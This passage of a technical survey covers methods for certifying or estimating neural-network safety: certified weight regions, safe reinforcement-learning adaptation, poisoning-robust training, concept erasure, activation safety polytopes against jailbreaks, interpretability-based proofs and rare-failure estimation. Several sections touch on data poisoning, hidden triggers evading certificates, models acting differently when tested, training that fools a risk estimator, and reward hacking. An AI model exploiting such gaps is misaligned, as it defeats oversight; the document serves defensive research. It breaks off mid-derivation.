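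These results are the first of their kind for systems that include a language model, but the language model's weights stayed fixed. The certificate covers only a single linear layer, which is the easiest case for interval bounds. Each class has its own weights in that layer, so the bounds are exact for each example. The results provide little evidence about fine-tuning a whole chatbot.

### Safe actions in every listed state

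Good average performance doesn't rule out a rare disaster, so for some systems a developer would want a guarantee that covers every dangerous situation. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) provides one for small reinforcement-learning problems, in which an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn rewards.

Anisimov and colleagues start from a function that labels an action unsafe in a given state if it has any chance of leading directly to an unsafe state. In the game Frozen Lake, where an agent crosses a grid of ice, moving into a hole is unsafe. A state is *safety-critical* if at least one action there is unsafe. The specification is that the agent's top-ranked action is safe in every safety-critical state. They call a region of weights where this always holds a *Rashomon set*, and they find one by the same box-enlarging method.

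The top-ranked action can switch abruptly as the weights change, so the search needs a smoother quantity. It uses the total probability that the network gives to safe actions. If a state has $M$ safe actions, the threshold is

$$\sum_{\text{safe }a}\pi(a\mid s)>\frac{M}{1+M},$$

where $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. Above this threshold, the $M$ safe actions have an average probability of more than $1/(1+M)$, so at least one of them does too. The unsafe actions share less than $1/(1+M)$ between them, so none of them can rank first. With three safe actions out of four, the threshold is 75%.

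The test is sound but stricter than necessary. Suppose one of five actions is safe and has probability 0.25, while the other four have 0.1875 each. The agent would choose the safe action, but the test would still fail because it requires a probability above 0.5.

Anisimov and colleagues trained agents on one layout and then adapted them to another, with the hazards in different places. In the second game, Poisoned Apple, the agent collects safe apples and has to avoid poisoned ones. They compared their method with unrestricted training and with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which adds a penalty for moving the weights:

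$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{\text{old}})^2.$$

The Fisher information $F_i$ measures how strongly the network's output distribution changes when weight $i$ moves, so changing an important weight incurs a larger penalty. This discourages forgetting, but a large enough reward on the new task can outweigh the penalty. The table shows averages over ten runs after adaptation.

| Game and method | Critical states with a safe choice, old layout | Safe episodes, old layout | Reward, old layout | Reward, new layout |
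|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, unrestricted | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, EWC | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, certified | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple, unrestricted | 93% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Poisoned Apple, EWC | 93% | 100% | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| Poisoned Apple, certified | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |

In Frozen Lake, EWC chose safely in 94% of critical states but completed only 60% of its episodes safely, because one bad choice on the usual route is enough to end in a hole. The certified agents kept a perfect safety record on the old layout and learned the new one as well as EWC did. On a different set of layouts, the certified agents' performance on the new task dropped to 0.88 when the grid grew to eight by eight, while the other two methods still scored 1.00. The guarantee also doesn't protect performance on the old layout. In Poisoned Apple,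 every method lost about half of the 1.96 reward that agents had earned there before adaptation.

The comparison is a little unfair to EWC. Only the certified method had a complete list of unsafe actions, and the paper's settings list only one penalty strength for EWC. A stronger penalty might have preserved more safety but allowed less learning.

A developer with such a list also has simpler options. One is a *shield*, a filter that overrides unsafe actions as the agent runs and allows unrestricted training. Anisimov and colleagues object that a shield must always be running and can hide that the agent itself has forgotten how to behave safely. The developer can also check the finished agent in every critical state, which is quick on a four-by-four grid. The advantage of the certified region is that it keeps the agent safe at every step of training, so the finished agent will not fail that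 check. None of these methods makes the agent safe on the new layout, because the labels describe only the old one.

### Working out where training could have gone

We can also let training run and bound where the weights could have ended up if part of the data had been different, rather than forcing them to stay in a chosen safe region. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues developed this approach in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) for *data poisoning*, in which an attacker alters some of the training examples.

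Their algorithm tracks a box of weights alongside the normal training run:

1. The box starts as a single point, the initial weights.
2. At each step, the algorithm bounds the gradient over every network in the current box and every change the attacker could make to the current batch of examples.
3. It moves the lower limit of each weight by the most unfavourable gradient in one direction and the upper limit by the most unfavourable in the other.

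The final box contains every network that training could have produced under the attack. If interval bounds show that every network in the box meets a specification, then the trained network will meet it despite the attack.

If an attacker can insert any example, its gradient could be enormous, so training has to *clip* each example's gradient to between $-\kappa$ and $\kappa$. Replacing $n$ examples in a batch of $b$ then changes the average gradient for each weight by at most $2n\kappa/b$ in the first step. With one replaced example in a batch of 100, $\kappa=1$ and a step size of 0.1, each weight moves by at most 0.002 from its normal value. A batch of 10,000 reduces that to 0.00002. In later steps the gradient bounds also have to cover every network already in the box, so the box keeps growing.

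Sosnin and colleagues tested the method on a classifier that separates normal from abnormal retinal scans. They trained it without the rarest abnormal condition and then fine-tuned its final layers on batches of 6,000 scans, half of them showing that condition. An attacker would have to mislabel about 600 scans in each batch for the guaranteed accuracy to fall to the classifier's accuracy before fine-tuning. On handwritten digits, the method gave better guarantees than a competing one based on random noise only when the attacker changed few labels. It never beat a third method, which trains 3,000 separate models on different parts of the data and takes a vote.

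Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, extended the approach to removed data, such as when a patient withdraws consent. They assume that the initial weights, the order of the examples and the training settings are the same in every version of the run. A certificate for a whole dataset covers at most $n$ changed examples in total, since they could all fall in one batch. Tracking the box typically adds less than twice the normal training time, but useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual.

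The same bounds can help predict how a model will perform on new data. If replacing any one training example can hardly change the model's loss, the model cannot be relying much on memorised examples. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker turn this into a bound on the *generalisation gap*, the difference between a model's average loss on new data and on its training data. They first bound the effect of replacing one example, giving less weight to datasets that differ more from the real one. They then multiply the result by about 3.9, at their default settings and 95% confidence, to allow for chance variation in the sample. Their largest tests certified classifiers on top of three language models, including Gemma-4-E2B. The bounds were orders of magnitude tighter than other sound bounds, but they apply to the average gap over possible training sets rather than to the gap for a particular trained model.

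### How much a certified region can cover

A certified region preserves only what the specification measures in the original model. No region exists around a model that fails the specification, so Anisimov and colleagues train the agent further on safe actions before looking for a region. If the original model has a hidden trigger that almost never appears in $P$, its average failure is still low, and the method will certify a region around it. Anisimov and colleagues avoid this problem by checking every critical state, but that requires a finite list of states and a correct label for every action.

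A more basic difficulty with large networks is that a safe box has to be narrow enough for its worst corner, even if ordinary training would never reach it. If a neuron has 1,000 inputs, each equal to 1, and every weight can move by 0.001, the neuron's sum can move by 1, because the box includes the corner where all the weights move in the same direction. Random changes of the same size would typically move the sum by about 0.03. Tighter bounds would not remove this effect, because that corner is in the box.

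Interval bounds get looser as they pass through more layers. Uncertainty about an early weight affects everything after it, so the search lets early layers change very little. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that in deep networks these layers can become effectively frozen, leaving most of the remaining freedom in the last few. That may be enough for a developer who only wants to retrain a classifier on top of a fixed model, but fine-tuning that has to change the model's internal processing would need much larger regions than anyone has certified. Null-space methods restrict only the direction of an update instead of computing a region, but they rely on a local description of curvature that, according to *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026), does not hold during real fine-tuning.

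## Guarantees drawn from a network's internal workings

Interval bounds grow loose in deep networks because they do not account for how the parts work together. Many researchers therefore think a useful guarantee for a large network must use its internal structure. One approach constrains the activations by removing certain information from them or keeping them inside a region. Another turns an explanation of how the network computes its answers into a proof, or into an estimate when a proof is infeasible.

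### Removing a concept

If a layer's activations contain no information about some concept, nothing computed from them alone can depend on that concept. A developer might use this to stop a hiring model from using gender, or to stop a chatbot from behaving differently when a prompt looks like a test. *Concept erasure* edits the activations to remove this information while changing as little else as possible.

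*LEACE* (2023) solves the problem exactly for linear classifiers, which compute their scores as weighted sums of the activations. Let $X$ be the activations and $Z$ the class, such as the gender of the person a text describes. The paper proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess, one that ignores $X$, exactly when every class has the same mean:

$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid Z=i]=\mathbb{E}[X]\quad\text{for every class }i.$$

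A classifier "beats" the constant guess if it has a lower expected loss, for some loss that is convex in the scores. Convexity means that the loss at the average of several scores is never higher than the average of their losses, so replacing each activation with its class mean cannot raise a linear classifier's expected loss. If the class means are equal, the classifier gives every example the same score after this replacement, which is a constant guess. Conversely, if the means differ, adjusting the best constant guess slightly along the difference lowers the standard cross-entropy loss.

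An eraser therefore only has to make the means equal. Setting every activation to zero would do that, but it would destroy everything else too. The LEACE formula makes the smallest change, in average squared distance, of any map of the form $Px+b$:

$$r(x)=x-W^{+}\,\Pi\,W\,(x-\mathbb{E}[X]).$$

Here $W$ rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, $\Pi$ picks out the directions that correlate with the class, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. A concept with two classes has at most one such direction, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes, so a representation with thousands of dimensions loses very little.

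The paper gives an example with four equally likely points, in which the second number is the first plus the label.

| Activation | Label | Second number set to zero | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | +1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | −1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (−1, 0) | +1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| (−1, −2) | −1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

The class means are $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, so a linear classifier can use the second number to help predict the label. Setting that number to zero makes the means equal, with an average squared change of 2. LEACE instead replaces it with the first number, which is the part of the second number unrelated to the label, and the average squared change is only 1. Both methods move the two classes onto the same points, so no classifier, linear or nonlinear, can tell them apart.

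### What a nonlinear classifier can recover

Classes with equal means usually still differ. Suppose class A consists of $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and class B of $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. Both means are $(0,0)$, so LEACE changes nothing. But the two-neuron network from the discussion of verifiers, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$, outputs 0 for every point in A and 2 for every point in B. The later layers of a real network contain many such neurons, so they may still be able to use a concept after LEACE has erased it.

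Even a linear classifier can sometimes find the concept, because accuracy is not a convex loss. Suppose that along some direction class A has the value 3 a quarter of the time and −1 otherwise, while class B is always 0. Both classes average 0, but if they are equally common, the rule "below −0.5 means A" is right 87.5% of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes a related point about ranking. In this example, a random member of B scores higher than a random member of A 75% of the time.

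The experiments show a similar limit. *LEACE* erased gender from the activations that BERT, an older language model, produced for short biographies. Logistic regression could then predict gender no better than chance. The accuracy of a profession classifier fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and a measure of how differently it treated men and women in the same profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. However, refitting the classifier to the erased activations raised this measure to 0.158. The theorem allows this because the erasure equalises the mean activations for all men and all women, but the means can still differ within a profession, such as among nurses. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore distinguishes the overall condition from one that holds within each group of the task.

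LEACE can also erase a concept from every layer, but it has to fit the layers in order because each edit changes the next layer's input. Erasing parts of speech ("noun", "verb" and so on) from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions had no visible effect. The model therefore relied heavily on part-of-speech information. In Pythia-6.9B, the error rose further, from 0.64 to 3.57, which is worse than the 2.66 that guessing from word frequencies alone would give.

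A guarantee against every nonlinear classifier is probably unattainable. The activations could contain the concept in encrypted form, and then even finding it would be intractable under standard assumptions. The *LEACE* paper conjectures that blocking a general nonlinear adversary requires either destroying other information or knowing in detail how the data arise. It also leaves open whether a network trained with erasure in place would learn to encode the concept nonlinearly.

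### Safe regions learned from examples

Rather than remove information, a developer can try to keep the activations out of dangerous regions. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, propose a "safety polytope" for this purpose. A small encoder converts the activations $h$ at one layer to a list of features $z(h)$, and the safe region consists of the activations that satisfy $K$ linear inequalities:

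$$\varphi_k\cdot z(h)\le\xi_k\qquad\text{for }k=1,\dots,K.$$

Training on labelled safe and unsafe texts sets the encoder, the directions $\varphi_k$ and the thresholds $\xi_k$, but does not change the language model's weights. The method checks the model's activations before each new token. If they violate an inequality, it looks for the smallest change that makes them satisfy all the inequalities, and the model continues from the changed activations.

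The region cut the average success rate across nine kinds of attack from 12.92% to 0.26% for Llama2-7B, from 55.77% to 3.25% for Ministral-8B and from 27.57% to 11.81% for Qwen2-1.5B. Scores on a broad test of knowledge hardly changed. The region was fitted to data from only the three most effective attacks on each model, and it also helped against other attacks. However, Ministral-8B produced incoherent text under many attacks, so some attacks on it may have failed only because the answer was gibberish.

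The idea starts from a theorem, but the result is not a proof of safety. Lindner and colleagues proved in 2024 that when a decision problem's safety limits are linear in known features, any mixture of behaviours known to be safe is also safe. The safe examples therefore span a region in which every behaviour is guaranteed to be safe. The standard algorithm computes the region's sides in time that grows as $N^{\lfloor d/2\rfloor}$ for $N$ examples in $d$ dimensions, and two of the three models have 4,096 dimensions. Chen and colleagues therefore train a classifier to find the sides. This loses the guarantee, because the classifier can put an unsafe activation inside the region. Its labels were right 84% to 91% of the time on test data.

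An exact solution to the correction step would guarantee that the activations satisfy the $K$ inequalities, but the experiments use a few approximate steps, which do not. Only experiments can show whether satisfying the inequalities prevents harmful text, and label accuracy is a poor guide. For Llama2-7B, an ordinary neural classifier labelled examples better than the polytope (97% against 91%) but gave weaker protection when the researchers used it for steering. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a rigorous theory and that existing results on learning polytopes need assumptions that are hard to verify in practice. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) uses the same polytope to classify hidden states, and it too is evaluated by measured accuracy.

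Control engineers can prove that a system that starts in a safe region will stay there. They define a *barrier function* that is positive inside the region and negative outside, then prove that the system's own motion can never take the function from positive to negative. The equivalent for a language model would be a proof that activations inside the polytope can never produce a harmful answer.

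### Turning an explanation into a proof

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to explain a trained network by reverse-engineering the algorithm its weights carry out. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses such explanations to prove lower bounds on accuracy. The researchers trained 151 single-layer, attention-only transformers to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of inputs.

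The networks all work in much the same way. They attend mostly to large numbers and copy whatever they attend to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number 1 smaller, so 50 gets more than 200,000 times as much as 40. Cases where the numbers are close are harder. With 50, 49, 49 and 49, the largest number gets only about 53% of the attention, though that is still typically enough to make 50 the answer.

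There are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. A brute-force proof runs the network on all of them and needs no explanation of how the network works. With five numbers instead of four, the computation would grow about 80-fold, so brute force soon becomes infeasible as inputs get longer.

The "cubic" proof checks far fewer cases because attention produces a weighted average. Suppose the largest number is 50, the last is 40 and the others are 10 and 20. If the network is right whenever the remaining places contain only 50s, 40s and 10s, and also whenever they contain only 50s, 40s and 20s, then it is right when they contain both 10 and 20. The proof therefore needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Adding a fifth number to the input would multiply the computation by only about 1.6.

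Even shorter proofs bound parts of the calculation separately instead of checking every set of three numbers. They assume the worst about whatever they leave out, which Gross and colleagues call *pessimal ablation*. The table gives averages over the 151 networks. "Unexplained dimensions" counts the free quantities that a proof still has to check because the explanation does not settle them.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
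|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% | $2^{30}$ |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 95.31% | $2^{14}$ |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% | $2^{13}$ |
| Sub-cubic, without regrouping | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% | $2^{13}$ |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than brute force and loses under five points. The proof with the next-lowest computation takes only 16 times less than the cubic proof and loses another 25 points.

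The last two rows differ by one algebraic trick. Suppose one part of a score is $10y$ and another is $-10y+z$, with $y$ and $z$ between 0 and 1. The sum is $z$, so it never falls below 0, but bounding the two parts separately gives a minimum of −10. Moving the $-10y$ term from the second part to the first gives the exact minimum of 0. Choosing which term to move requires knowing which quantities matter in each part of the network, and the interpretation identifies them. Among the proofs that treat attention scores as depending only on the size of each number, bounds also tended to be tighter for networks where this was closer to true.

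These guarantees cover the whole input distribution without sampling, but they are still too loose to bound rare failures usefully. The cubic proof leaves about 787,000 inputs on which the network might be wrong, while the actual number of errors averages about 13,000. To prove a failure rate below one in a million, a proof would have to show that the network is correct on all but 16 inputs.

### Errors that nobody can explain

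Gross and colleagues identify the main obstacle as what remains after the explanation, which looks like noise. The attention scores come from a product of four matrices. One pattern, "larger numbers get more attention", dominates this product and is about 620 times as strong as the next. Replacing the whole product with that pattern causes only a small error. Replacing each of the four matrices with its own main pattern would make the proof shorter, but the prover must then allow for the worst way the four errors could combine. The resulting error bound is orders of magnitude larger than the real error and makes the accuracy guarantee worthless.

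When each weight can vary within a range, the worst combination of weights causes a similar problem. An explanation that accounted for the noise would help, but Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases no short explanation exists. If they are right, the problem would get worse with each added layer. Their networks had only one layer and no multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the blocks of ordinary neurons that alternate with attention layers in most transformers.

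*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents the method as a way to grade explanations. A verifier program takes the weights and an explanation and returns a proved bound, and a good explanation gives a tight bound from a short computation. This test is stricter than asking whether an explanation sounds plausible. It can also be unfair, since a correct account of the main algorithm may still give a loose bound if the leftover noise is large.

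### Estimates without proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) funded the work on compact proofs, but its own research now focuses on estimates. A *heuristic explanation* predicts a network's behaviour by tracing it through the weights, using plausible assumptions that need no proof, such as the independence of two quantities. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets the aim of learning more about a network's outputs than random sampling reveals. The conjecture behind it, the *matching sampling principle*, is that for any architecture, some "mechanistic" method does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks with that architecture.

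In a June 2026 post for ARC, one of its researchers acknowledges that "mechanistic" has no clear definition. The working rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The post illustrates this by estimating an average score for the whole numbers up to $2^{30}$, where a number scores +1 if it has an even count of prime factors and −1 if the count is odd. Suppose we check 1,000 numbers and find that 520 score +1 and 480 score −1. Sampling gives an estimate of 0.04. The mechanistic method starts from the presumption that the scores are balanced and unrelated, so the 1,000 results provide no evidence about the rest. Those results add up to 40, and dividing by $2^{30}$ gives an estimate of about 0.00000004. This is much closer to the truth, because the scores do balance almost perfectly.

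ARC is mainly interested in failures too rare for testers to see. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set up a version of this problem with known answers. They used transformers with one, two and four layers and simple input distributions, such as random English words. For each model and distribution, they chose 256 tokens that the model ranks first with a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They measured the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion runs, then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs.

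*Importance sampling* searches for inputs that make the target token more likely, then reweights the results to correct for the search. *Activation extrapolation* instead uses ordinary inputs. Its main version splits each observed activation into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 activations into 4.3 billion synthetic ones, enough to detect very rare events. Both methods performed better than plain sampling, and importance sampling performed best.

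Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation extrapolation because it could in principle warn of a failure even when no search can find an input that triggers it. Importance sampling has to find such an input, and it gives an estimate of zero if it can't.

The risk is that uncorrelated parts may not be independent. Suppose two quantities are usually 0, but once in a thousand inputs both become either +10 or −10, with independent random signs. Their correlation is zero. Both equal +10 once in 4,000 inputs, but treating them as independent gives an estimate of once in 4 million. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) find that the errors on Wu and Hilton's problem are mostly overestimates rather than underestimates. They also object that the earlier evaluation adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody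 would have in practice.

The new method estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. For example, a probability of one in a billion is the product of nine probabilities of one in ten, each of which is easy to estimate. The new method had less bias than the older one, and did better in the one-layer and four-layer models when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the older method could do better because it tended to overestimate. That tendency may be preferable in an audit of catastrophic risks, but it isn't guaranteed to hold in another model. The new method also depends on a fitted description of typical activations, and its estimates are only as good as that description.

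### A theorem for random networks

After the language-model experiments, ARC's team moved to simpler networks, according to the talk *Low probability estimation*. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output without running it on any inputs. For one neuron, this is a textbook calculation. If $z$ follows a standard normal distribution, the average of $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is exactly $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.399. An estimate from ten thousand samples would typically be off by about 0.006.

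For a whole network, the method summarizes the distribution of activations in each layer with *cumulants*. These are the means, the covariances and, if needed, higher-order numbers that measure departures from a bell curve.

1. It starts with the cumulants of the inputs, which follow a bell curve.
2. At each weight matrix, it updates the cumulants by an exact rule.
3. At each layer of neurons, it approximates the new cumulants with the first few terms of a series.
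4. At the output, it returns the mean.

To reach a typical error of $\varepsilon$ in a network of width $n$, sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. The best version of the new method provably takes time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$. The theorem applies to networks with random weights, a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, in the limit of large width and for small enough $\varepsilon$. It bounds the error on average over random networks, so it does not certify the estimate for any particular network.

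In experiments at width 256, the method beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The researchers also estimated how often an output neuron's input exceeds a high threshold. Using as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, their estimates had an error under 30% for events as rare as about one in 570,000, which that many samples would almost never include.

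Networks with random weights do nothing useful, so nobody deploys them. ARC compares its result for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, and expects the next step, following a network through training, to be much harder. The method could already train a small network to imitate a random one, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. ARC has also launched a public contest to improve on its algorithms for random networks.

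### Whether proof asks too much

If nobody can briefly explain why random errors stay small, a safe network may have no short proof of its safety, and a developer who requires one will reject it along with the unsafe ones. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing the worst case with a typical case. Mathematics offers some support for this, because an estimate that assumed prime factors were independent was good without a proof. According to the ARC post, nobody had proved that assumption, though it would follow from the Riemann hypothesis.

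A proof has the advantage that a developer can see when it fails. If it relies on a bad explanation of the network, it guarantees only 35% accuracy, or 0%, which is clearly useless. With an estimate, the developer can't tell a bad result from a good one. The ARC post acknowledges that such an estimator "could have terrible performance" when its assumptions fail. It argues that every failure has a structural reason, which someone could find and feed back into the estimator. This is a conjecture, and it does not help a developer who has no sign that the estimate is wrong.

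The assumptions are also most likely to fail in trained networks. Training selects weights that work together, so quantities that would be independent in a random network may be closely linked. ARC hopes eventually to train models to lower their own estimated risk of catastrophe. Such training could lower the estimate either by removing a danger or by changing the model so that the estimator misses it. The estimator would have to remain accurate under this training, and nobody has built one that does.

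Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights could hide an algorithm this way, no analysis of the finished network would reveal it. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record each structure as it forms. The post says that ARC's researchers do not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of this step. Other researchers already use measurements called susceptibilities to track how internal structure responds to the training data.

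## Using the loss landscape to choose what a network learns

Susceptibilities come from a research programme that tries to use training data to choose a network's internal structure in advance. *You Are What You Eat* sets out the reasoning. The training data determine the shape of the loss landscape, which affects which low point training reaches. Each low point is a network with its own internal algorithm, which determines what the network does on new inputs.

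The paper compares AI development to industrial chemistry, because in both fields engineers control the ingredients and the conditions. Chemical engineers know what product they will get, but AI developers don't know a system's exact properties in advance. On this view, developers can control those properties reliably only through the geometry of the loss landscape and the network's internal structure. Interpretability methods infer that structure from a trained network. The reverse task, finding data that produce a chosen structure, is called *patterning*.

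The parentheses task shows why geometry might help. Equal-Count and Nested both fit the training data perfectly, so training loss cannot distinguish them. But the loss landscape can have a different shape around each solution, and researchers can estimate that difference.

### The volume around a solution

The measurement comes from *singular learning theory*, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades. The theory covers singular models, such as neural networks, in which many weight settings compute the same function.

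Suppose $\theta^*$ is a low point of the loss. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is less than $\epsilon$ above the loss at $\theta^*$. This volume shrinks as $\epsilon$ falls, and the *local learning coefficient* $\lambda$ measures how fast:

$$\lambda(\theta^*)=-\lim_{\epsilon\to0}\log_2\frac{V(\epsilon/2)}{V(\epsilon)}.$$

For small $\epsilon$, each halving leaves a fraction $2^{-\lambda}$ of the volume. Two networks with a single weight $w$ show how this works:

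- If the loss is $w^2$, the weights with loss below $\epsilon$ lie between $-\sqrt\epsilon$ and $\sqrt\epsilon$, so $V(\epsilon)=2\epsilon^{1/2}$. Halving $\epsilon$ leaves $2^{-1/2}$, or about 71%, of the volume, and $\lambda=1/2$.
- If the loss is $w^4$, then $V(\epsilon)=2\epsilon^{1/4}$. Halving $\epsilon$ leaves about 84%, and $\lambda=1/4$.

The second valley has a flatter floor, so more weight settings remain acceptable as the standard tightens. If $d$ weights each raise the loss quadratically, $\lambda=d/2$, and a weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives the example of a loss $(u+v)^2$. Raising $u$ and lowering $v$ by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so these two weights together contribute only 1/2. The coefficient $\lambda$ therefore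 behaves like half the number of directions that the data determine, and a lower value means a simpler solution. Directions in which the loss rises slowly count only partially.

Ordinary measures of flatness depend on the units of the weights. If we measure $w$ in units ten times larger, the loss $w^2$ becomes $100w^2$ and looks a hundred times steeper. But halving $\epsilon$ still leaves 71% of the volume where the loss is below $\epsilon$. Lau and colleagues proved in 2025 that smooth, reversible changes of coordinates do not change the coefficient that describes how this volume shrinks, as *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports.

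Nobody can measure volumes directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Researchers instead sample weights near $\theta^*$, with probability proportional to $e^{-n\beta L(\theta)}$, and compute

$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\,\big(\langle L\rangle-L(\theta^*)\big).$$

Here $L$ is the average loss over $n$ training examples, the angle brackets denote an average over the sampled weights, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss. For the loss $w^2$, the average of $w^2$ over the samples is $1/(2n\beta)$, so the formula gives exactly 1/2. For $w^4$ it gives 1/4. The usual sampler is a form of gradient descent with added random noise and a pull towards $\theta^*$ that keeps the samples near it.

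### Why a simpler solution can win with a higher loss

In Bayesian learning, training produces a probability distribution over weights, the posterior, which is proportional to a prior distribution times $e^{-nL(\theta)}$. The probability of a region $U$ around a solution $\theta^*$ is proportional to $Z_n(U)$, the integral of this product over $U$.

Most of the integral comes from weights whose loss is within about $1/n$ of the minimum, because the exponential is tiny everywhere else. By the definition of $\lambda$, the volume of those weights is roughly $n^{-\lambda}$. The integral is therefore about $e^{-nL(\theta^*)}\,n^{-\lambda}$. Its negative logarithm, which physicists call the free energy, is

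$$-\log Z_n(U)\approx n\,L(\theta^*)+\lambda(\theta^*)\log n.$$

The exact expansion also has smaller terms, which grow no faster than $\log\log n$. For two competing solutions $A$ and $B$, subtracting gives the logarithm of the odds in favour of $A$:

$$\log\frac{p(A)}{p(B)}\approx n\,(L_B-L_A)+(\lambda_B-\lambda_A)\log n.$$

If the losses are equal, only the second term remains, and the solution with the lower coefficient has the higher probability. This principle is called *internal model selection*. With 10,000 examples, a valley shaped like $w^4$ gets about ten times as much probability as one shaped like $w^2$ with the same minimum loss.

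The principle can also favour a solution with a higher loss. Suppose $A$'s loss is 0.01 higher than $B$'s, but its coefficient is 50 lower. Then $A$ is more probable as long as $0.01\,n < 50\log n$, where $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

| Examples $n$ | Penalty for higher loss, $0.01\,n$ | Advantage of simplicity, $50\log n$ | Log-odds for the simpler solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 461 | +361 |
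| 54,500 | 545 | 545 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 576 | −424 |

The posterior favours the simpler solution up to about 54,500 examples and the more accurate one beyond that. The change is abrupt, from near-certainty in one solution (log-odds of 361) to near-certainty in the other (log-odds of −424).

This is why *You Are What You Eat* warns that a perfect specification may not be enough. Even if the training data make the intended behaviour the only solution with the lowest possible loss, a simpler, wrong solution can still dominate until there are enough examples. Rare situations make the problem worse, because errors in them hardly raise the average loss. For example, a collision-avoidance network might learn a shortcut that is right everywhere except in head-on encounters. If these make up one in ten thousand training examples and the shortcut adds 1 to the loss on each, the average loss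 rises by only 0.0001. With the same difference of 50 in the coefficient, the shortcut would dominate until there were about 7.9 million examples.

Wang and Murfet describe a similar risk for agents that learn from rewards. If the cheese in a maze is often but not always in the corner, the policy "go to the corner" earns less reward than "go to the cheese" but may be simpler to represent. They suggest that reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, could have a related cause.

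These calculations use an approximation for large $n$, and *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that its errors could be enormous for a large network with a realistic amount of data. In the example above, if the terms left out of the approximation favoured the simpler solution by 500, the crossover would move from 54,500 examples to about 108,000.

The post also objects that the formula requires the flat directions to be exactly flat. For example, the loss $w^4+0.000001\,w^2$ has a coefficient of 1/2 because the $w^2$ term is larger near zero, but only where the loss is below about $10^{-12}$. At any ordinary sample size $n$, the loss behaves like $w^4$, which has a coefficient of 1/4. An estimate made by sampling at a realistic $n$ is arguably more useful here than the exact limit, but the theorem is about the limit.

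### How a solution responds to the data

Changing the training data changes the loss landscape and the coefficient of each solution. A *susceptibility* predicts these changes without retraining. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced susceptibilities for language models, to measure how parts of a network respond when the training text shifts towards a particular kind, such as computer code or legal documents.

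The researcher first chooses an *observable* $\phi(\theta)$, a number that depends on the weights $\theta$. *Susceptibilities and Patterning* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) explains that what the susceptibility measures depends on this choice. If $\phi$ is the loss on one example, the susceptibility measures how other examples influence that loss. If $\phi$ is the rise in loss when only one component's weights vary, the susceptibility measures how that component responds to patterns in the data.

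Now let a small share $h$ of the training data come from a new source. The susceptibility is the rate at which the average of $\phi$ over the posterior changes, divided by a constant:

$$\chi=\frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{\partial\langle\phi\rangle_h}{\partial h}\bigg|_{h=0}.$$

It takes three steps to turn this into something measurable:

1. The loss becomes $L+h\,\Delta L$, where $\Delta L(\theta)$ is the loss on the new source minus the loss on the old data.
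2. The probability of each $\theta$ is therefore multiplied by $e^{-n\beta h\Delta L(\theta)}$, or about $1-n\beta h\,\Delta L(\theta)$. Weights that do relatively badly on the new source lose probability.
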